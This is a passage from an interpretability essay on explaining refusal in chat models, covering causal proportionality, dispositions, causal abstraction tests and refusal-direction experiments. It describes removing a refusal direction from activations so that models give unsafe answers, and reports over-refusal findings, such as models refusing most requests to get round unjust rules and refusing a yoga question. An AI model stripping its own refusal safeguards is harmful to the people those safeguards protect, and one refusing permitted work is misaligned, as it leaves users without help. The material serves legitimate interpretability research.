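If a variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, it matches Sophie's pecking perfectly, because she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. The requirement then gives no reason to prefer red as the cause. The natural repair is to require that the cause cover all the circumstances in which the effect would or would not occur, which makes red a better cause than scarlet. But Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so a cause that combines all of these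 with red would be better still. By the same reasoning, the best explanation of a fall in the number of rabbits would cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake", without specifying which one occurred.

| Cause cited for Sophie's peck | Contrast | Counterpart for refusal | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Cyan | The state produced by one bomb request, against one pie request | Leaves out other requests |
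| Red | Any other colour | A high value along the direction, against a low one | None, if the rest is irrelevant |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation | None of these | Any state that leads to refusal, against any that does not | Says almost nothing about what happened |

Franklin-Hall argues that a stability requirement doesn't stop a variable from including more and more causes. Each added cause does bring its own background conditions (for instance, red targets work only in the light), but those conditions can be built into the variable. The variable then lists every complete situation in which Sophie would peck, so it is exhaustive and perfectly stable but explains almost nothing.

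The problem is worse in a network than in a pigeon, because any function of the activations can serve as a variable. A researcher could train a classifier whose output matches the model's refusals almost perfectly, call that output the cause, and learn nothing about how refusal works. A direction computed from a narrow set of requests may instead be too specific, like the scarlet–cyan variable, and seem general only because nobody tested other kinds of request.

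### Two replies, and what stays open

Woodward replies that the lumped cause confuses variables with their values. A target cannot be scarlet and cyan all over at once, so these are two values of one variable. But an experimenter can tickle Sophie whatever the colour of the target, so tickling is a separate variable. A blindfold would stop Sophie from responding to red but not to tickling. Only the version with separate variables shows what happens when one route is blocked in this way, so it is better by the revised requirement.

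Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, starts from the interventionist view that explanations serve to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. From "the target was red" we can infer that changing only its colour would have prevented the peck. We can't infer this from the lumped explanation, which leaves open the possibility that somebody was tickling Sophie. Blanchard therefore gives an explanation credit for covering mutually exclusive alternatives, such as other shades, but not for adding independent causes. Blanchard's specificity principle also counts against explanations that suggest interventions that would have made no difference. Red is a better explanation than scarlet because it covers more shades, and better than the lumped cause because it is more specific.

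Suppose a model refuses if a request is harmful or if its operator has banned the topic. It refuses a request for help building a bomb, a topic its operator has not banned. "The request was harmful" is a more useful explanation than "the request was harmful or the topic was banned", which wrongly suggests that lifting a ban might have changed the answer.

I think these replies deal with the emptiest variables but leave much open. Woodward offers no general rule for when to lump causes together. Blanchard covers only explanations of single events, and accepts that a very abstract answer may be fine for a general question, such as why pigeons peck. Developers mostly ask general questions, such as why a model refuses a whole class of requests. Franklin-Hall shows that interventionists need a further limit on variables but does not supply one. One option is to require metaphysically "natural"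 properties, which Franklin-Hall distrusts. Another, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already manipulate. That would favour directions, since steering is easy, but the right level would then change with the available tools.

Both replies also require causes that we can change one at a time, but directions often overlap. If r₁ and r₂ are unit vectors, adding c·r₁ to the residual stream also changes the value along r₂ by c(r₁·r₂), which is zero only when the two are at right angles. An experimenter can correct for this only after finding both directions. So a "harm" direction and a "refusal" direction might be separate causes or two rough measurements of the same one, and steering along just one of them may not show which.

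Franklin-Hall also limits the argument to comparisons between coarse and fine versions of a single cause. This excludes comparisons between a black box and its inner workings, because a description of the workings always answers more questions. A circuit of heads partly describes inner workings, since it would show how the network computes the value along the refusal direction. Proportionality therefore gives no reason to prefer a direction to a complete and correct circuit. Woodward claims only that the coarser explanation can be no worse for a chosen effect, and that we should compare explanations that somebody can actually produce. At present, nobody can produce the complete circuit.

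### Refusal as a disposition

The distributed account, which treats refusal as a disposition, gives the coarsest description of the three. Philosophers specify a disposition by a condition and a manifestation. For the fragility of glass, the condition is being struck and the manifestation is breaking. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), having a disposition just means that the manifestation would occur if the condition did.

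"Harmful requests" may be the wrong description of what triggers refusal. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when there was no separate safety concern. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience, but this did not lead them to help. The condition that triggers refusal in these models seems to include rule-breaking as such. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss this.

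The simple analysis also has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material would not break if someone struck it, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition, meaning that it keeps the disposition from showing without removing it. A disposition can also vanish just when its condition arrives, as when a device cuts the power to a live wire whenever a conductor is about to touch it. An object can also appear to have a disposition it lacks. For example, a separate filter that blocks a harmful answer makes a chatbot look disposed to refuse, even if the model behind it would have complied.

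Suppose a model refuses by default but complies in some contexts. David Lewis proposed that a disposition requires an intrinsic property that would combine with the triggering condition to cause the disposition to manifest. In a network, the natural candidate for this property is the weights. A prompt does not change the weights, so the context has not destroyed the basis of the disposition, though fine-tuning might. We could say that the context masks a disposition to refuse. Alternatively, we could follow the philosophers Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who hold that the packed glass is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. On their view, the model only ever had a disposition to refuse outside such contexts.

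The outputs are the same either way, but examining the model's internals can make one description more useful. If the value along the refusal direction rises as usual and the model still complies, something later in the network is blocking its effect, much as packing does. If the value never rises, the model has probably not treated the request as one to refuse, and the narrower disposition describes it better. This test works only if the direction is a good measure of the state that normally leads to refusal.

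A disposition's categorical basis is the underlying structure that an object has whether or not anything triggers the disposition. A vase, for example, is fragile because of its irregular atomic structure. *Unfinkable dispositions* separates two roles that people usually give the basis, which are to explain why the object has the disposition and to help cause its manifestation. In a network, the weights are why the model tends to refuse at all, while a high value along the direction may help cause a particular refusal. The direction account identifies this possible cause but explains little about why the model has the tendency.

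Different structures can also support the same disposition. Glasses and houses of cards are both fragile, for different reasons. Two chat models could refuse the same requests using different parts, so a circuit found in one might not exist in the other.

Saying that a model "is disposed to refuse" rules out a few other explanations for its refusals, such as an outside filter or a fluke of sampling. It also predicts refusals on new requests, provided that someone states the conditions in advance. If researchers infer the conditions from refusals they have already seen, and call every exception masking, they are only restating the behaviour, like someone who says a powder causes hallucinations because it has "hallucinogenic power". Even a well-tested disposition doesn't explain why the model has it or what would change it. Researchers need to find its basis to answer those questions.

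### Neurons or populations

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the brain. *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (Barack and Krakauer, 2021) contrasts two ways of explaining cognition. The Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains it by what specific neurons do and how they connect. The Hopfieldian view, after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a space and explains cognition by movements within and between such spaces. Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view and gave the identity and wiring of individual neurons a secondary role. In Woodward's terms, they expected the wiring to be largely irrelevant once we know the state of the population.

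Andy Zou and colleagues applied this contrast to language models in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They compared circuit research to the Sherringtonian view and made population-level representations their unit of study. They recorded a model's activity on contrasting prompts, extracted directions for concepts such as honesty, and used the directions to monitor and steer the model. The account of refusal as a direction grew out of the same general approach.

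In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly proposes treating a response as a path through the space of internal states, with refusal directions as signals that redirect it. To measure whether a mode of behaviour is harder to leave than to enter, Kelly proposes dividing the resistance to leaving by the resistance to entering. A single reading of a direction can't answer that question. The proposal has no results yet, and Kelly says that existing evidence does not establish the hypothesis.

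In 2025 the disagreement turned to where to put research effort. In April, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that circuit-level work might eventually allow something like a brain scan for AI models. In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott challenged that kind of hope in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that large networks are complex systems and that researchers should study them from the top down, just as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking every molecule. That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to methods it could test on practical safety problems.

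The weather comparison supports the top-down approach less than it seems to. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who note that nobody needs to model quarks to model a bulldozer, because processes at very different scales happen to be largely separate in nature. Nobody has shown that training produces a similar separation in a neural network. Training rewards a model for its outputs, which does not obviously ensure that a few directions will summarise everything that matters for refusal. The top-down approach may still be right, but researchers have to check this for each behaviour and cannot infer it from physics.

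An explanation can also combine levels. Woodward expects the best explanations in psychology to do this, because some facts about neurons probably still matter once the psychological facts are held fixed. For refusal, a mixed explanation might cite the direction for most requests and add particular heads for contexts where the direction alone gives the wrong prediction.

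## Causal abstraction: a formal test of a description, and its limits

The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple description matches a complicated network. Roughly, a description matches if changing something in it and changing the corresponding thing in the network always lead to the same result. Researchers need such a definition to check whether a few directions or a few heads summarise what matters for refusal.

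*Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces the theory to 2017 work by Rubenstein and colleagues, who started from a puzzle about cholesterol. Some experiments suggested that higher total cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease, and others suggested that it lowered the risk. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with different effects, so the result depended on which kind had changed. "Raise total cholesterol" was therefore not a well-defined intervention. The value along a direction is also a kind of sum, so an intervention on it can be ill-defined in the same way.

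### Models, interventions and the matching condition

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small circuit as their example. It contains XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. Four inputs, A₁ to A₄, feed two gates, and a third gate compares the results:

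B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂)
B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄)
C = XNOR(B₁, B₂)

So C is 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists use the same task, with pictures instead of numbers, to test whether children and animals can compare relations.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with something else, most simply a fixed value. If we set B₂ to 1, C depends only on B₁, whatever A₃ and A₄ are.

Now take a detailed model L, such as a neural network, and a simpler model H. To compare them, we need a map τ (tau) that translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω (omega) that translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

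τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model. Both must give the same result.

The maps must together reach every state and intervention of H, but they need not cover everything that could happen in the network. Even an exact match therefore guarantees nothing about interventions that ω leaves out.

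### The XNOR circuit inside a neural network

Constructive abstraction adds to exact transformation the requirement that a particular part of the network correspond to B₁. Each variable in H is assigned its own non-overlapping group of variables in L, and a separate map for each group turns the group's values into a value of that high-level variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with a network of thirteen units, which have four inputs x₁ to x₄, two hidden rows of four, and one output. The first hidden row computes

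h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, which measure how much the members of each pair differ. The second row and the output then compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

When the inputs are 0 or 1, p and q are also 0 or 1. y is 0 if p and q are equal and 0.01 if they differ, so y is 0 exactly when the circuit's C is 1.

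We can match the two models by assigning B₁ to the group {h₁, h₂} and giving it the value 1 when those units are equal. B₂ is matched to {h₃, h₄} in the same way, and C is 1 when y is 0. The second hidden row corresponds to nothing in the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proves that every alignment of this kind combines ignoring some variables, grouping others, and merging values. Here the merged values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both mean that the first pair differs. Replacing "scarlet" with "red" in a description also merges values, so proportionality enters the formal theory through this operation.

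We can test the correspondence between the network and the circuit with an interchange intervention. We first run the network on (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches, and y is 0.01. We then replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from a run on (0, 0, 1, 1), which are both 0. The output becomes 0, so the network behaves as if both pairs matched. The equivalent step in the circuit is to set B₁ to 1, which changes C from 0 to 1, so the two models agree.

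Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ran every test for a similar handmade network whose inputs are three shapes: 81 inputs, 6,561 interventions that copy from one other input, and 531,441 that copy from two. Their code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them. This amounts to a guarantee because the tests cover every case, which is impossible when the inputs are requests in English.

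### Interchange intervention accuracy

For larger networks, researchers sample pairs of inputs and count. Each pair has a base input, on which they run the network, and a source input, from which they copy some activity. They make the corresponding swap in the high-level model and compare outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

accuracy = (pairs with the same output after the swap) ÷ (pairs tested)

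Although the copied values come from real runs, the base and the source can still combine into a state that no single input produces.

### Three units that vote

A toy network shows how the test treats the three accounts of refusal. The network has three units, which we can think of as attention heads that write to the same place. Each unit carries 1 if the request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the network refuses if the sum of the units is at least 2.

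The description under test has one variable, S, between the request and the response. S is 1 for harmful requests, and the model refuses when S is 1. The question is what in the network corresponds to S.

| What we swap | Harmful run, (1, 1, 1), becomes | Harmless run, (0, 0, 0), becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one unit | (0, 1, 1) or similar: still refuses | (1, 0, 0) or similar: still complies |
| Any two units | (0, 0, 1) or similar: complies | (1, 1, 0) or similar: refuses |
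| The component along (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0): complies | (1, 1, 1): refuses |

Suppose we take S to be one particular unit. Swapping that unit's value between a harmful and a harmless run should then flip the response, but it never does. The description is still 50% accurate if we test all four combinations of harmful and harmless base and source equally often, because in half of them the base and source are of the same kind and the description correctly predicts no change. A score of 50% on this test is therefore no better than the score of a part that does nothing.

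The direction account passes the test. If S is the component along (1, 1, 1), the description correctly predicts the response for every pair, because this component determines the sum and the sum determines the response.

The distributed account is also right that no single unit is necessary, but that claim alone doesn't specify anything to swap. If we state it as a majority vote among three units, the account also passes the test, and it predicts the response to all eight combinations of ones and zeros. So both accounts are true of this network. The final step reads the direction, and the majority vote describes how the units contribute to it.

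The head-circuit account does worst, though it has some support. All three pairs of units pass the test equally well, and the units act in parallel, so there is no basis for identifying one pair as the circuit.

Lowering the toy's threshold from 2 to 1 reproduces the odd result from Llama-2-7b-chat, where six heads could cause refusal but removing them did not stop it. Copying one unit from a harmful run into a harmless run now causes refusal, while copying that unit from a harmless run into a harmful run changes nothing. A description that equates S with that unit now scores 75%.

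### A network in which the direction fails too

Now suppose each unit responds to a different kind of harm. A request about weapons gives (1, 0, 0), one about fraud gives (0, 1, 0), one about hacking gives (0, 0, 1), and a harmless request gives (0, 0, 0). The model refuses if any unit reaches 1.

All three harmful requests have the same component along (1, 1, 1), so this direction separates harmful from harmless perfectly. Replacing that component in the weapons run with its value from a harmless run leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). No unit reaches 1, so the model complies. The same happens with fraud and hacking, so removing the direction ends every refusal.

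The reverse swap fails. When a harmless run receives the component from a weapons run, its values become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the model still complies. This is the cholesterol problem again, because (1, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) both add up to 1 but only the first leads to refusal. The sum therefore isn't the variable the network responds to.

No other single direction works either. Let w = (w₁, w₂, w₃) be a direction of length one. Copying the weapons component along w into a harmless run gives w₁·w, and an entry of that vector can reach 1 only if w points exactly along unit 1. The same argument for fraud requires w to point along unit 2. A description with three variables, one for each kind of harm and each aligned with its own unit, passes every test. Since unit 1 is also the direction (1, 0, 0), we could equally say that this network has three refusal directions.

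The failure would be easy to miss. With four requests there are 16 ordered pairs, and the description based on (1, 1, 1) is correct for 13 of them, or 81%. It fails only on the three pairs that test whether the direction can cause refusal at its natural strength. Strong steering would hide these errors, because three times the natural amount gives (1, 1, 1), and the model refuses. A researcher who removed the direction and then added a large multiple of it would see both expected effects.

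### Directions, heads and features as choices of variables

The toy networks used units and directions side by side. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues justify this with translations, which redescribe a network reversibly, so no information is lost. In one of their examples, two units each hold a mixture of two inputs because the coordinates are rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the coordinates back changes only our description of the network, and each unit then holds one input.

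The split of the residual stream in the last section, h = s·r + u, is a translation of this kind. It rotates the coordinates so that the refusal direction r becomes the first axis and s becomes an ordinary variable that a researcher can swap. Attention heads don't need a translation, because their outputs are already separate variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues count a sparse autoencoder as an approximate translation, because in practice it never reconstructs the activations perfectly.

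A set of new variables is allowed only if interventions on them obey two rules. Interventions on different variables must have the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must completely override the first. Overlapping directions can break the first rule, because steering along one changes the value already set along the other. A linear map can fix this by holding one value constant while the other changes, but the change then no longer follows the original direction.

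Researchers can also search for a suitable translation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the most common method, distributed alignment search. The method rotates the activations from two runs, swaps part of the rotated vectors and rotates back before the network continues. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis all give linear features, whose values come from projecting the activation vector onto a line. They differ in how they choose the line. Alignment search chooses it by how well the swaps work, whereas the 2024 team used a difference of averages.

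Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also fit ablation into the framework. Their high-level model of an ablation has only three variables: the input, the output, and whether the researcher has removed the part. An ablation can therefore show whether the network uses the part, but not what values the part takes or how those values affect the output. This makes interchange tests much harder for a direction to pass than a removal test.

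### Partial fits

No description of a real network is likely to match it exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define an approximate version of causal abstraction. To use it, a researcher has to choose how to measure the difference between two states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. Interchange intervention accuracy takes an average, while earlier work by Beckers and colleagues took the largest error.

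The choice of measure should depend on what the description is for. An average over typical requests suits prediction, but a guarantee depends on the largest error, and by that measure the description that scored 81% fails completely. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some kinds of input and not for others.

An average can also be hard to interpret. If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the description could be mostly right, or it could be completely misleading about what the network does. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) raise this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and suggest using different descriptions for different inputs.

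Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. In its first four layers the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In between, no simple description fitted well. One of the better ones, "add the first two numbers, then the third", was only partly accurate. So they sorted the inputs into groups and assigned each group the description that worked best for it. Inputs that none of the descriptions fitted went to a trivial model, which goes from input to answer in one step and is always right because it specifies nothing about what happens in between.

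A researcher can always raise the accuracy by sending more inputs to the trivial model, but the hypothesis then explains less. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs that get a non-trivial description the strength of the hypothesis. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single descriptions covered at most about half of the inputs at perfect accuracy, while two combinations of descriptions covered 75% and 88%. At a required accuracy of only 80%, every description covered all the inputs, so that threshold was too lenient to distinguish them.

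In a mixed explanation of refusal, the trivial model could cover the requests that neither directions nor heads explain, which would show a developer where the mechanism is still unknown. But Pîslar and colleagues worked with at most 1,000 inputs and could score them all. With open-ended requests, someone would have to state in advance which requests belong to which group, because otherwise they could explain away every failure by regrouping the requests.

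The trivial model also shows why a perfect score can be easy to get. It scored 100% at every layer in the addition task because 256 dimensions were enough to carry everything that affected the answer. A large enough part of a chat model's late layers could pass a test for refusal just as easily.

### More than one description can pass

In the first toy network, three different pairs of units and one direction all scored 100%, but many other directions would too. Copying the component of a harmful run along a direction w into a harmless run gives a vector whose entries sum to (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)². The model refuses if this sum is at least 2, which is true for every direction within about 35 degrees of (1, 1, 1). These directions also pass when the component is copied from a harmless run into a harmful one. The test therefore rules out single units but cannot identify the exact direction.

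In general, passing a causal abstraction test does not single out one description of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several maps between a given network and a given algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation shows that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where in the network each high-level variable is. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can match the same network.

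Additional interventions can narrow the choice. Suppose someone claims that units 1 and 2 are the whole mechanism of the first toy. Swapping unit 1 alone changes nothing, but swapping units 1 and 3 together flips the response, so unit 3 also plays a part. The original score could not reveal this because the alignment treated unit 3 as a variable to ignore. Two teams that report different mechanisms for refusal could look for a deciding intervention in the same way.

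### The objection that any algorithm fits any network

The choice of translation can make the test much too easy. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small circuit that has the same four inputs as before but only two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing later in the circuit uses it. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies it. The circuit never compares the second pair separately.

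Now define B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = XNOR(D₁, D₂). This redescription is reversible, and in the new variables the circuit is the original one, in which the output depends on two separate comparisons. D₁, which had no effect on the output, now counts as a cause of it, because changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed requires changing D₂ too, and the change in D₂ changes the output. In the same way, a unit that only records that a request is harmful could look like a cause of refusal.

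Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is almost universal. They allow any reversible map on the activations of each layer, however complicated, and make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
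4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Given these, any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly under interchange interventions. The proof relies on the flexibility of the map. Every input produces distinct activations in each layer, so a sufficiently flexible map can assign those activations whatever values the algorithm has for that input. A swap then produces a new combination of values. Some pattern of activations leads to the output that the algorithm gives for this combination, so we can design the map to translate the combination into that pattern.

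For refusal, this means the same model could perfectly match an algorithm that recognises harm in an early layer, one that recognises it in a late layer, and one that refuses for reasons unrelated to how the model works.

Experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to judge whether two pairs of vectors show the same relation, which is the XNOR task with richer inputs. With linear maps, the accuracy of the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, and an interpretability researcher would normally conclude that the variables were no longer there. With non-linear maps, built from small reversible networks, accuracy was near perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy.

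Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on a task in which a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the recipient accordingly. Using non-linear maps, the researchers matched it with 100% accuracy to randomly initialised models of every size they tried. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training. The researchers could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately, in effect using the map to steer them to the right answer.

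One algorithm for the first task, which copies the first input forward, was harder to match and stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the map was too small, since the information seemed to be present in the network. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but researchers may not be able to learn it from data.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical object implements almost any program. One common answer was to require the object's causal structure to match the program's. Geiger, Harding and Icard read the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because it applies even under this requirement.

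### The first reply: restrict the maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. These may pick out what a network really uses, because later parts of the network can easily read information that is available linearly. The Pythia results fit this explanation. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's performance on the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them favour linear maps, but they can't justify the preference formally.

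One drawback of allowing only linear maps is that they can miss real structure. In the second toy network, no single direction worked, but the largest of the three values, which is a non-linear variable, does. If we raise that value to 1 in a harmless run and keep the differences between the units the same, we get (1, 1, 1), and the model refuses. If we lower it to 0 in a weapons run, we get (0, −1, −1), and the model complies. This variable accurately describes the rule for refusing, but a ban on non-linear maps would exclude it.

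Researchers disagree about whether real models store variables non-linearly. Clearly non-linear representations have been found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although some features need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger. They call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss part of a mechanism, but if they allow any map, no description can fail the test.

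Linear maps can also give misleading results. In the Pythia experiments, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps themselves had partly learned the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps find spurious features, which link causally unrelated parts of a network so that together they imitate the hypothesised variable. More flexible maps were more likely to find such features. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a spurious feature doesn't prove that the real one is absent, since the network might store it in a form that the map cannot find.

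Researchers who trained powerful probes faced the same problem years earlier and never settled on one solution, but some of their precautions apply here. One is to report how accuracy rises as the map becomes more complex. Another is to measure how well the same map does when there is nothing to find. For refusal, a researcher could fit the same type of map to a copy of the model with random weights. If it scores nearly as well there, the score on the real model is not evidence for the mechanism.

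### The second reply: judge a description by what it predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because each match gives a way to control the network, at least in principle. But they deny that every such match is an explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the map, and after further training.

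Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child has learned to compare the items in each pair and then compare the results, the skill should carry over when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, that explanation of the skill was wrong or at least too broad. The same reasoning favours maps that use the network's own variables, since only those are likely to take the right values on unfamiliar inputs. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, where other prediction methods could fail.

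Sutter and colleagues similarly found that, in the recipient task, a learned non-linear map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. They agree that generalisation should play a central role.

This reply seems the stronger of the two, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how networks store information, and it tests a description on one of the jobs a developer needs it for. But it only works if the new inputs differ in kind from the training examples, as the new names did. Sutter and colleagues got their score of over 80% on untrained networks using examples held back from training, so the usual practice of splitting one dataset in two would not have exposed the problem.

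For refusal, that means fitting the map on some kinds of harm and some languages, freezing it, and testing it on others. In the second toy network, a researcher who fitted a direction only to weapons requests and harmless ones would settle on unit 1 and score 100%, even on weapons requests not used in the fitting. The first fraud request would reveal the mistake, because the model would still refuse after the swap. Success on many new kinds of request would give a developer good reason to rely on the description for prediction, but no guarantee, because the next kind might use an untested unit.

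## Experiments on directions in activation space

The direction account comes from a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Later experiments mostly confirm that such directions control refusal, but they have also revealed many more directions, which makes it less clear that any one of them is the mechanism.

### The 2024 experiment

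For each model, the team recorded the residual stream on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the averages:

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

Dividing r by its length gives a vector r̂ of length one. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the projection of x onto r̂, and to induce refusal they added r:

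removal: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂
addition: x′ = x + r

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with averages of (5, 5) for harmful instructions and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request gives x = (10, 5), its value along the direction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Removing that component leaves (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), whose value along the direction is 0. Adding r to the harmless average gives (5, 5), which is the harmful average.

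In this example, addition moves a typical harmless activation to where harmful ones normally lie, while removal sets the value to 0, even though harmless instructions average 2. Removal can therefore push a network outside its ordinary range, which Craver and colleagues warn against in their matching condition.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction r throughout the network sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe answers common. A separate classifier checked the answers for unsafe content, so the result doesn't depend only on their opening words. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions from a set of 100. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

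The direction also seems to carry over between languages. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed a direction in one language in which a model had learned to refuse and found that it also worked in others.

The effect of removing the refusal direction can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Arditi and colleagues tested removal on a second set of 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests without its prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but to only 4.4% with it. For Qwen 7B, whose prompt is minimal, the figures were 74.8% and 79.2%. Some of Llama-2's refusals may therefore depend on a mechanism that removal does not disable, although further tests suggested that the content of the prompt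 was not the whole explanation.

### What it means to select a direction

For each model, the team computed a candidate direction for every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the response. They tested each candidate on separate validation prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and induced it when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour.

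This standard is stricter than picking a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) adopts it for claims about mechanism. The paper's probe rested only on correlation and did not meet it, which is the main reason the paper reports behaviour instead.

The 2024 result is not circular, because the selected direction was tested on new prompts, but the selection does limit what the result shows. The experiment establishes that at least one direction works, not how many others would, and Arditi and colleagues called it an existence proof. The side effects they measured were also small partly because they chose a candidate with small side effects. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates of this kind had side effects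 too large for them to be usable.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation, instead of subtracting averages, to search for a direction that controls refusal when added or removed, and whose removal leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few perpendicular basis directions in non-negative amounts.

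Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones were less consistent, and some of the 256 directions sampled from each worked poorly. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions.

A network that responds to a single quantity can still have a cone, so a cone alone doesn't show that there are several mechanisms. Suppose a two-dimensional network refuses when its two values add up to at least 4. Harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0). Removing the first coordinate from a harmful request leaves (0, 3), which adds up to 3, so the network complies. Removing the second has the same effect. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages, (3, 3), has a length of about 4.24. Adding that length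 along either coordinate to a harmless request brings the total to about 4.24, so the network refuses. Every direction between the two coordinates also passes both tests, so the network has a cone even though it responds only to the sum.

Wollschläger and colleagues also set the strength of addition by the length of the difference of averages. An interchange intervention would be a harder test to pass. In the toy network, copying the first coordinate from a harmful run into a harmless one gives (3, 0), and the network still complies.

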